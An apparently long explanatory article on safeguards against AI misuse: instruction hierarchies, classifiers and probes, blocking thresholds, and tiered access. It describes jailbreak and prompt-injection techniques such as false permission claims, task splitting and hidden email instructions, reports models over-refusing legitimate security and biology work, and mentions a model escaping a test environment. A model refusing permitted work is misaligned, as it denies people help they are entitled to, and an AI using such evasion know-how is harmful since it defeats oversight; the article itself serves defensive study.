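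Operators and developers can also use the system prompt to remind a model of its safety training. Xu and colleagues tested one such reminder against 13 attacks and measured the relative reduction in each attack's success rate. On Meta's Llama 3 8B, the reductions ranged from 62% to 100% and averaged 91%. On Mistral 7B, they ranged from 0% to 78% and averaged 31%. The reminder cut one attack's success rate from 97% to about 3.5% on the Llama model, but only from 91% to 76% on the Mistral model.

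Xu and colleagues think the Mistral model responded less because its safety training was weaker. Both models are old and small, but their explanation makes sense because a reminder can only trigger behaviour the model has already learned. Wong and colleagues saw a similar pattern with a defence that cleaned up and reworded each request and chose a stricter system prompt for suspicious ones. It lowered the attack success rate from 36% to 28% on the model with safety training, but only from 60% to 55% on the one without.

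The reminder that Xu and colleagues tested added about 87 tokens, or pieces of words, to each request. That is few enough to make it worth using on a model that responds to it, but it does not replace refusal training.

### Ranking instructions

A system prompt is useful only if the model gives it more weight than a user's demand to ignore it. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and their colleagues at OpenAI (2024) argued that models often failed to do this. They compared the problem to a computer on which every program runs with full administrator rights. They proposed ranking the system prompt first, the user's messages second, and text from web pages and other tools last.

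A model should follow a lower-ranking instruction when it is compatible with the higher-ranking ones. If the system prompt tells the model to act as a car salesman and the user asks it to speak Spanish, it should do both. If the user tells it to sell a car for $1, it should ignore that instruction, or refuse if it can't do anything else useful.

Wallace and colleagues taught this distinction with two kinds of artificial examples. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces placed at different levels. The model learned to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, it learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking instruction. The researchers treated every instruction found on a web page as conflicting, which is simple and safe but rules out some legitimate uses.

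After this training, GPT-3.5 Turbo did better on all the main tests and improved by 63% at keeping its system prompt secret. Its resistance to jailbreaks rose by more than 30%, even though Wallace and colleagues had deliberately left jailbreaks out of the training data. Describing the ranking in a system prompt, without the training, was much less effective. The retrained model sometimes refused harmless requests that looked like attacks, and the researchers expected powerful attacks to keep working.

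*Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini* (Willison, July 2024) reported security researcher Johann Rehberger's finding that the model's instruction hierarchy did little to stop common prompt injections. Rehberger concluded that system instructions were "still not a security boundary" and that nobody should rely on them alone to protect data or control sensitive tools.

OpenAI has since built the ranking into its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company's rules rank highest, followed by those of developers (its word for operators) and then those of users. A few hard rules, such as the one against helping to make a bomb, apply to everyone. Most of the rest are defaults that people can change. For instance, a user can override the default against abuse by asking the model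 to insult them. Under the October 2025 version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025), models should obey users and developers except in certain categories, where they should refuse or give a "safe completion", an answer that helps as far as it safely can.

OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not fully meet the target described in the Model Spec. Training can lag behind changes to the rules and can never cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and behave differently when the situation changes.

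The newest detailed results from OpenAI come from Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, who state the ranking as a mathematical rule. Start with B₀, the set of all possible answers. Then go down the ranks, where Cᵢ is the set of answers that the i-th party's instructions allow. At each step,

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they do not.

In the bank's case, OpenAI's rules first remove dangerous answers, and the bank's prompt then narrows the rest to banking. A customer who asks for Spanish narrows them further, to banking answers in Spanish. A customer who asks for a weapon recipe is requesting an answer that has already been removed, so the request has no effect. This narrowing rule is exact, but the model only learns to imitate its results from examples, so it isn't guaranteed to work out which answers remain.

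Guo and colleagues retrained OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini on deliberately easy tasks, such as keeping a PIN secret or including a certain word in every answer. A short program could check each result, so the model could not succeed by fooling a judge. A second model, with its safeguards removed, wrote messages meant to make GPT-5 Mini break its instructions. It could test and revise each message, so the attacks became harder to resist as GPT-5 Mini improved. Other tasks penalised needless refusals. Without those tasks, the model's helpfulness score on safety-related conversations was 0.61 instead of 0.77.

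Across 16 tests, the retrained model followed the higher-ranking instructions 94.1% of the time, up from 84.1%. With a safety policy in its system prompt, it gave unsafe answers in 0.7% of a set of difficult conversations, compared with 6.6% for the original. Its score on conflicts between operators' and users' instructions rose from 83% to 95%, but its score on conflicts between OpenAI's and an operator's instructions stayed at 86%.

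They also hired 127 people to attack the models. For each combination of model and task type, those who succeeded shared a bounty, usually $510.

| Model | Average attempts per task | Tasks on which the attacker succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 33 | 36.2% |
| Retrained GPT-5 Mini | 52 | 11.7% |
| Retrained GPT-5 Mini with a separate check on its answers | 43 | 7.1% |

The attackers tried harder against the retrained model and succeeded about a third as often. But they attacked the same sort of easy task used in training, because a program cannot grade weapons advice. The experiment therefore measures how well the model keeps to its instructions under pressure more than how well it refuses dangerous requests. An automated attacker that kept learning also got steadily better at beating the retrained model, whose parameters stayed fixed.

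Retraining also lowered the model's win rate against OpenAI's older o1 from 71% to 66%, and its score on a measure of user preference from 0.46 to 0.40. Extra precautions, such as repeating the important instructions after the user's message, had helped the original model. On the retrained model, they mostly added little protection while causing a larger loss of ability, and some made it less robust.

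Current models do much worse when instructions have more than a few levels of priority. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) reports results from ManyIH-Bench, a set of 853 tasks with up to 12 levels of conflicting instructions. GPT-5.4 got 39.5% right, despite scoring above 99% on tests with two levels. The best of the ten models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 42.7%. Limited training may explain part of this. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found no earlier published method that trained models on more than three or four levels. More varied training does seem to help, since *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) reports that training on direct clashes between goals improves behaviour in realistic use, even when the clashes are artificial.

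### Claims of permission

Even with better ranking of instructions, a model can learn that a message came from the user but not whether that user is a security tester or a thief. OpenAI points out that the model has only the current conversation to go on, and that this rarely shows the person's full situation or intent.

In August 2026, Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, published an analysis of prompt logs that coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini had left on attackers' machines. The hackers had exposed the logs online by accident, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini et al., 2026) reports that the models' safeguards gave little protection. Most of the time the user claimed to be allowed to do the work and the model complied, and the researchers found no sophisticated tricks. IT Brew's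 *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?* mentions users who said they were working on a bug bounty, in which a company offers to pay people for finding its flaws.

Refusals often came too late or did not matter. One model refused to help the operator of a denial-of-service attack, which floods a website with traffic until it fails, but by then the attack tools already existed. After a model refused another user's request, that user switched to an uncensored one, which completed the task. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* adds that criminals broke their projects into pieces too small to look harmful. Ranking instructions does not help against this, because no single piece breaks a rule.

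The people who left these logs exposed were careless and may not be typical attackers. More careful criminals may use subtler methods, although they have little reason to if a plain lie works. Biasini found that skilled attackers got far more out of the same models than novices, who mostly ended up with crude tools they could not improve.

In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026), ChatGPT, Claude and three other models rejected an unsupported claim that the user was their developer. The hosted models replied that they had no staff records or other trusted way to check. Models also can't check a claim to be an authorised security tester, but that claim is much more plausible, since many people do such work and ask for the same help as a criminal would.

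Claiming authorisation can even make some models more likely to refuse. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined requests from legitimate defenders of computer systems. Models refused 21.8% of the requests in which defenders stated that they had authorisation, but only 13.7% when the researchers removed the statement and left the tasks the same. Among requests that contained words associated with attacks, models refused 50% of those that mentioned authorisation and 28.7% of those that did not.

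This treatment is unfair to honest users, but there is some reason for it. Suppose 1,000 people ask for a program that probes a network for weaknesses, 900 of them professionals and 100 criminals. Anyone can easily claim to have permission. If half the professionals and all the criminals do so, the claim comes from 450 honest people and 100 dishonest ones. Only about 82% of those who claim permission are honest, compared with 90% of everyone who asked, so the claim makes a request slightly more suspicious.

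Now suppose someone checks identities and contracts before the conversation starts, and 80% of the professionals but only 1% of the criminals pass. That leaves 720 professionals and one criminal. The check is useful because it is much harder for criminals to pass than for professionals. Both can type the same sentence into a chat equally easily, so better training cannot make that sentence evidence of who typed it.

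Stricter refusals would not fix this, because they also hinder defenders. In *The safety penalty*, also written for Talos, Bianco (2026) complains that increasingly restrictive models slow down security teams that are responding to an attack, while attackers face no such limits. When IT Brew asked Biasini whether attackers would always find a way to make models act maliciously, he found it hard to see a path forward, because models also need to support legitimate work.

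Developers should therefore check authorisation outside the model. When the model acts on someone's behalf, as the bank's assistant does, ordinary software can check each action as it happens. When the user only wants information, there is no later action to block, so the developer has to establish who the user is before the model answers.

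## Classifiers that block requests and answers

An attacker who persuades the model to comply gets past its refusal training and its system prompt at once. A classifier is a smaller automated system that judges requests or answers separately from the main model and can block them. It can therefore stop an answer that the main model would have given.

### The path of a request

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to purify a particular chemical. In a system with every kind of check, an input classifier reads the request first. If the request looks dangerous, the system blocks it. Otherwise, the main model begins to answer.

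For each token it reads or writes, the model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and uses them to predict the next token. A probe is a very small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate how likely the conversation is to be harmful. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation.

An output classifier checks the model's answer. Users like to see an answer appear as the model writes it, so the classifier has to evaluate unfinished text. It can stop the answer mid-sentence, but the user will already have seen the words before that point.

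When one of these classifiers flags a request or answer, the system can refuse or pass the request to a weaker model. Anthropic chose the second option for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the user gets a notice, and the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. This still gives some help to people with innocent questions, without giving criminals anything that Opus 4.8 would not have given them anyway.

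### Anthropic's first classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an input classifier and an output classifier trained on examples generated from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary English about what the model may and may not help with. For chemical weapons, the rules allowed explanations of high-school chemistry and forbade help with purifying restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training wrote sample requests and answers for each rule. The researchers then made more examples by translating these, rewording them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, and added many harmless requests. When a new danger appears, the developer can edit the rules and generate new examples.

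After every token, the output classifier scores how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the score passes a set threshold, the answer stops there.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. Each could earn up to $15,000 for finding a single jailbreak that got the prototype to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers estimated that participants spent about 4,700 hours in total, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400. An automated grader compared the answers with those of a model that had no safeguards. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of that model's answers. One had seemed to, but it succeeded because an installation mistake let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer.

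The prototype also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it useless as a product. So the researchers wrote a much longer list of harmless topics, reset the thresholds and trained new, smaller classifiers. They tested these with automated attacks about chemical weapons, using 10,000 prompts according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers. Without classifiers, 86% of the attacks succeeded. The new classifiers reduced that to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

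The new version refused an extra 0.38% of real conversations, which is only 19 of the 5,000 sampled, and needed 23.7% more computation than the model alone. The increase in refusals was larger for questions about chemistry.

These results come from two different systems. Human testers spent the thousands of hours attacking the version that refused 44% of its traffic, while the version practical enough to use was tested mostly with automated attacks. Anthropic has since reported that a bug bounty on the first generation found one universal jailbreak.

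Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the human attackers' prompts to measure how much each safeguard contributed. Safety training reduced the attack success rate only from about 16% to 14%, whereas an input classifier brought it down to 2%, and adding an output classifier brought it to 0.5%. The rate was low even without safeguards, probably because many attackers had reworded the questions until they were barely harmful.

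### Reading the request and the answer together

The first generation used one classifier that checked only the request and another that checked only the answer, so attackers looked for exchanges in which the request and the answer each seemed harmless alone. For instance, they scattered a request through harmless material, or had the model reply in disguised language that made sense only alongside the request.

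These tricks also make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested two of them on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74% right, but only 49% under one attack and 32% under the other. The wide gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that lowers accuracy even less.

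An "exchange classifier", which reads the answer in the context of the request, closed the gap. It was more robust than the pair of classifiers it replaced but cost 50% more to run. A cheaper classifier was added in front to save money. It screened all the traffic and sent about 10% on to the exchange classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable at this first stage because each one leads only to a second check.

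In the final design, the first stage is a probe on the model's activations. Its basic form is

p = σ(w · a + b)

where a is the list of activations at one token, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The researchers averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time during training, so that a single odd word would not condemn a whole answer. They also had to deal with the fact that a harmful conversation often starts harmlessly. A probe trained in the usual way learns to be suspicious of the innocent opening, because the label "harmful" covers the entire exchange. They therefore gave most weight in training to the places where the probe was most confident of harm.

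A probe of this kind on a mid-sized open-weight model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier, with 4 billion parameters, needs about 8 billion. The probe and the classifier also tend to make different mistakes, and combining them worked better than using either alone or combining two separate classifiers.

About 5.5% of traffic sets off the probe and goes to a second classifier, built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two raw scores,

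z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

and blocks the exchange if z is too high. Cunningham and colleagues had people attack each design with eight weapons questions. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever one technique got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

| Design | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused |
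|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

Anthropic says the final design adds about 1% to the computing the model itself uses, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

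The gain in robustness is less certain. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. But if the final design were no better than the first, they would have had about a 12% chance of finding one vulnerability or none in that many attempts. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

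Anthropic also describes the 0.05% refusal rate, measured over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. The drop is about a third when compared with the first-generation design as Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it for their comparison, and the two middle designs refused slightly less.

### Google DeepMind's probes

Google has put probes into its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash. These probes check only what the user sends, not the model's answer. The researchers chose computer security partly because requests to attack a system are hard to distinguish from requests to defend one.

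Long prompts were the hardest to classify. Some test prompts ran to more than 900,000 tokens, with one harmful request in the middle of ordinary code. The simplest probe scores every token and takes the average, so a short harmful passage barely changes the result, and this probe missed 99% of the long attacks. Taking the highest score instead finds the passage, but in a text that long something harmless nearly always scores high too. One probe of this type caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. The researchers compromised by averaging over ten tokens at a time and then taking the highest average.

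They compared this probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which they prompted to act as a classifier.

| Type of prompt | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| *Harmless prompts wrongly flagged* | | |
| Ordinary coding requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Long coding requests | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Innocent questions about security | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| *Attacks missed* | | |
| Short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks | 3.0% | 6.1% |
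| Attacks spread over several messages | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| New jailbreaks written by another model | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe does about as well as the language model in most rows, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The paper's text ranks a related probe above all the language models, but its main results show Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro slightly ahead. A combined system did better than either alone. It uses the probe's result when the score is clearly high or low and sends the roughly 8% of prompts in between to Flash. The error margins were wide, so the ranking could change in another test.

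Every method in the comparison was weak against attackers who adapt to the defence. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do little to reduce the success of such attackers.

### When almost every request is harmless

A false positive rate of 0.7% may be a bigger problem than a miss rate of 42%, because harmless requests are much more common than harmful ones.

Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier that catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones would block 99 harmful requests and about 50,000 harmless ones each day. Only about one blocked request in 500 would be harmful, so a developer who treated each block as proof of bad intent would accuse a large number of innocent people.

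The developer can reduce the false positives by moving the threshold. A classifier produces a score, and someone has to decide how high the score must be before the system blocks a request. To see what the choice does, assume that the scores of harmless and harmful requests each follow a bell curve of the same width, placed so that one threshold gives the figures above. Other thresholds then give these results for a day's traffic:

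| Share of harmless requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500,000 | about 1 every 18 days |
| 0.5% | 50,000 | 1 |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | about 5 |
| 0.005% | 500 | about 16 |

Moving from the second row to the first blocks 450,000 more harmless requests a day and slightly less than one more harmful request. This might be sensible if the harmful request could help to start an epidemic, but would be absurd if it were for a phishing email. The correct threshold therefore depends on a judgment about how serious the harm could be.

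Kramár and colleagues explicitly gave the false positive rate on ordinary requests ten times the weight of the miss rate when they chose a threshold. Even so, at the proportions in the example, this weighting treats one missed attack as being as bad as 10,000 wrongly blocked requests, because one percentage point of false positives is 100,000 requests and ten percentage points of misses is ten requests.

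Sharma and colleagues instead set limits on false positives, then picked the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. They allowed an increase of at most half a percentage point on one collection of real chatbot conversations, with looser limits on two other tests.

The table doesn't account for attackers who reword a blocked request and try again. A stricter threshold leaves them fewer wordings that work, which is a reason to block some requests that are probably harmless.

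### The safety margin in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are likely to be harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls the likely harmless requests it blocks the safety margin. A jailbreak that only slightly misleads a classifier may then unlock a request in the margin rather than a dangerous one. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers than in any earlier release.

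In July 2026 Anthropic published the four categories that it trains these classifiers to tell apart.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Blocked |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing code that exploits a flaw, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Blocked for now |
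| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Many allowed, but a large fraction blocked as part of the safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing malware, responding to an attack | Allowed, apart from false positives |

Anthropic sorts these activities by who gains more from them. Defenders use some of the prohibited techniques too, such as methods for evading antivirus software, but the company thinks attackers gain far more from help with them. High-risk dual use is the everyday work of many security professionals, but the classifier can't detect whether a user has permission to do it. Anthropic therefore intends to block the whole category until it has better ways to restrict access to people it can trust. Vetted users can already get fewer blocks through separate programmes.

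The line between the two dual-use categories also depends on what other models can do. Finding a particular software flaw is high-risk while only Fable 5 can do it and low-risk once many other models can. Even a perfectly trained classifier will therefore go out of date as other models improve, and will need updating.

These categories describe what Anthropic wants the classifiers to do, but the classifiers don't always follow them. After an outside report of a jailbreak in June, Anthropic trained a stricter classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, both of which Anthropic lists as benign uses.

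Anthropic set a still larger margin for biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked because the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Biology is also hard to divide into safe and dangerous parts. For example, captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, came out of research on toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic chose to release the model to everyone else and make biologists wait for a more precise classifier, rather than hold the whole model back for weeks or months while it built one.

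In August it rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in much more detail, then retrained the classifier. The number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, fell by about 85%. Questions about lab results and school biology now mostly get through, but those about virology, toxicology and molecular design do not, so professional researchers still can't use Fable 5 for much of their work.

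Moving the threshold alone would have let through more dangerous requests as well as more harmless ones. Retraining can in principle reduce both missed dangerous requests and blocked harmless ones, because it improves the classifier's scores. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but it did not publish a miss rate to compare with the 85%.

### What over-blocking costs

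Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology news site, cites an early Anthropic figure that Fable 5 switched to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This can't be compared with the 0.05% of requests in the Constitutional Classifiers++ tests, because one session can contain many requests and Fable 5 has classifiers for more subjects. Tech Jacks Solutions also points out that an average means little to someone whose questions tend to trigger the classifier. In June, a microbiologist would have been blocked on almost every question, while a historian might never have been blocked.

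The effect on science questions was large enough to change the model's results in independent tests. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 ranked second on GPQA Diamond, a standard academic test, with a score of 93.18%, but ranked 94th with 55.56% when testers counted refusals as wrong answers. The safeguards must have blocked roughly 40% of the questions. Anyone choosing a model for laboratory work would want to know the score that counts refusals.

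Outsiders can measure how often a classifier blocks harmless requests, but the results can go out of date. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, which tested the classifier on harmless exam questions, warns that Anthropic can retune it at any time without changing the model.

Security teams have a more urgent complaint, which is that refusals delay their work. Bianco calls this lost time the "safety penalty". His main example is an incident in July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Hugging Face tried to investigate with its usual hosted model, which refused the forensic work. The company lost time switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with fewer restrictions. Bianco notes that Hugging Face could switch only because running such models is its business.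 He advises other organisations to record how often their models refuse and to have a replacement ready before an emergency.

He accepts that these safeguards make sense for ordinary business users, but points out that attackers can avoid them by using open-weight models. He thinks hosted models were so much better a few months earlier that the refusals were worth putting up with, but open-weight models have since closed most of the gap in reasoning.

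The strength of this argument depends on the size of that gap. If open-weight models were just as good, blocking would greatly hinder defenders without hindering attackers. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the model behind Fable 5, finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model. If so, the classifiers are useful because an attacker who settles for an open-weight model loses some capability, but a defender whose request goes to Opus 4.8 loses the same advantage. Some of the harm to defenders also comes from classifier errors. Anthropic lists responding to an attack and analysing malware as benign, so a classifier that blocked them would be failing by the company's own standard.

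AI researchers objected that, at launch, some of Fable 5's safeguards changed the model's behaviour without notifying the user, including on questions about AI research. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* criticised this on the day of release. Within two days Anthropic had replaced the hidden measure for AI research with a classifier like those for other subjects. Interconnects gave the company credit for the quick change but said that it did not fully restore trust. Users who are visibly blocked are inconvenienced but know to look elsewhere, whereas users who get a secretly weakened answer may take it for the model's best work and build on it.

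### Scoring refusals and answers together

A safety test that counted only refusals of harmful requests would give its top score to a model that refused everything. *Toward a safer future* (2026), from the independent AI model tester Artificial Analysis, introduced an index in December that tries to avoid this. The index is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless requests about the same type of harm that it answers, with more weight on refusals.

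Suppose a model's overall score is a weighted average, with two thirds of the weight on refusing harmful requests and one third on answering harmless ones. A model that refuses everything scores 100% on the harmful requests and 0% on the harmless ones, for a total of 67. A model that refuses 95% of the harmful requests and answers 90% of the harmless ones scores 93. The heavier the weight on refusals, the less a model loses by being overcautious.

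The index draws on four public tests and one developed by Artificial Analysis, which checks whether refusals hold up against common jailbreak techniques. Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models without added classifiers, since a motivated attacker would do the same. The scores for commercial models therefore reflect the whole system, including any safeguards around the model, while those for open-weight models reflect the model alone.

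The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. Artificial Analysis chose to start with these and plans to add more nuanced harms later. The index does not yet test the dual-use requests over which Anthropic and its critics disagree, such as help with an authorised break-in test, so a model could score very well and still be of little use to a penetration tester or a virologist.

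The score is also a poor guide to how many people a model will turn away in practice. Answering 99% of harmless test questions instead of 100% would barely change a model's position in the index. But if real requests were blocked at the same rate, a service with 10 million requests a day would refuse 100,000 of them.

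## Access control for people and for the model

A classifier's output depends only on the text it receives, so a security tester and a thief who type the same request get the same result. Access control lets the developer treat them differently by setting rules on who may use which model or capability. The term also covers rules on which data and tools the model may access. Rules for users help mainly against jailbreaks, and rules for the model help mainly against prompt injection.

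### Accounts, rate limits and identity

Accounts let the developer link each request to the same customer's earlier ones and close an account if it finds misuse. They also let the developer set a rate limit, a cap on how many requests one customer can send in a given time.

Many attacks depend on repetition, so a rate limit can slow them a great deal. Suppose it takes 20,000 attempts to find a wording that works. At 500 requests a day, a single account needs 40 days, but someone with 200 accounts can finish on the first day. The limit's effectiveness therefore depends on how hard it is for one person to open many accounts. An email address is free, a phone number costs a little, and a second passport is hard to get. Honest people would dislike having to show a passport for harmless requests, so it makes sense to keep identity checks for capabilities that could do serious damage.

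### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could build sophisticated attacks on software flaws without human help. Anthropic offered it only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Two months later it released a successor under two names, with the same price for both. Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 available to everyone, with classifiers that pass risky requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and at first only Glasswing partners could use it.

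Anthropic also planned a programme to give a small number of life scientists the model without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cybersecurity safeguards still on. This applies the principle of least privilege to customers, since a virologist doesn't need to write software exploits.

Most people lose little by using Fable instead of Mythos, because few sessions trigger the classifiers and Anthropic considers the two versions effectively equal in the rest. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a page about the November 2026 release, compares the two on one test of scientific research tasks, where Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. For cybersecurity and protein design, where the safeguards matter most, the page lists only the Mythos score.

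Every Fable 5 user has access to the full model through the classifiers, so a jailbreak that got past them would give a member of the public much of what Anthropic reserves for vetted partners. Mythos Preview was safer because people outside Glasswing could not send it requests and so could not jailbreak it, but this also made it useless to them.

Anthropic chose the first Glasswing partners itself and later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries. By November, security teams and life scientists could apply through separate verification programmes. Applicants normally have to let Anthropic keep their traffic for 30 days for safety monitoring. The developer also has to be able to check whether users meet an access rule. When the US government barred non-citizens from both models in June, Anthropic suspended them for everyone because it could not tell which users were citizens,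 according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*.

### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI started a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. It began with automated identity checks, and OpenAI then added higher tiers for people who did more to prove they were defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In August the company reorganised the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from the leading models at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) also cites the limited time defenders have to prepare before attackers use AI at scale as a reason for the change.

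Blue is for work such as analysing malware and checking patches, while Red is for advanced, authorised security tests. OpenAI lists what each tier unlocks:

| | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Not needed | Adults, companies, governments | Companies |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Standard refusals | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard refusals | Standard refusals | Fewer refusals |
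| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

Individuals applying for Blue must pass a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI also requires a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device holding a secret that nobody can copy off it. Vetting makes an account more attractive to steal, but a thief who has only the password can't log in without the key.

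Even after approval, an administrator has to switch the access on for particular employees or projects, and in OpenAI's coding tool the user then has to turn it on before making a request. A criminal who takes over a marketing employee's account at an approved company should therefore get only the ordinary model. The model still refuses some requests even under Red.

OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that these checks will not prevent all misuse and presents them as a way to reduce risk alongside other safeguards. That seems right, because a passport check can establish who someone is and an employer can confirm their job, but neither shows how they will later use the model.

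### Who is left out

Individuals can't apply for Red. Blue excludes anyone under 18 and people in regions where OpenAI doesn't offer the programme. If the identity check fails, OpenAI's support staff can't overrule or explain the result. In a forum post titled *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher described getting into Anthropic's programme at once but failing OpenAI's verification, even though the identity-checking service had accepted the documents. This is one person's account, but OpenAI has separately admitted that it removed some individuals' access because of a technical fault in its verification process. It told them to apply again.

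Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, argued that advanced defensive tools should be available to smaller security teams and open-source developers rather than controlled by a few closed-model companies. Volunteers maintain some of the software that large companies depend on, and they may have no employer to vouch for them. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) describes an OpenAI partner programme that lets vetted security firms use its trusted-access model in products for their customers. This is a partial remedy, since a small business can get some of the benefit without passing the checks if it can afford the product.

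OpenAI restricted its GPT-5.6 models much more broadly. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced on 26 June that they would start as a limited preview. OpenAI said that the US government had requested this and that it had told the government which partners were taking part. According to Bloomberg reporting cited by The Next Web (2026), the government approved customers one by one. The Next Web called it the first launch of a leading American model under a government-managed access list. The restriction excluded people with harmless uses, such as spreadsheet help, as well as potential attackers. OpenAI complied but objected to making such a process the long-term default. GPT-5.6 Sol has since become generally available, and the tiers now restrict only its help with security tasks.

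### What the model may reach

Vetting the user doesn't help when the attack arrives in the user's email. Suppose an accountant has an AI assistant that summarises and answers her email. Her mailbox holds 40,000 messages, many with clients' tax records attached. An attacker sends her an email with hidden instructions, and the model follows them.

If the assistant can read the whole mailbox and send email to any address, it can find the tax records and send them to the attacker before the accountant has opened the email. If it can also delete messages, it can remove the copy from her sent folder. The mail server would allow every step because the assistant has permission to take it.

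If the model doesn't have permission to send, the same email still fools it, but it can't send out the tax records. It can still write a false summary or hide a message from the bank. Those are real harms, but the accountant may be able to notice and correct them, whereas she can't undo the leak of a client's tax number.

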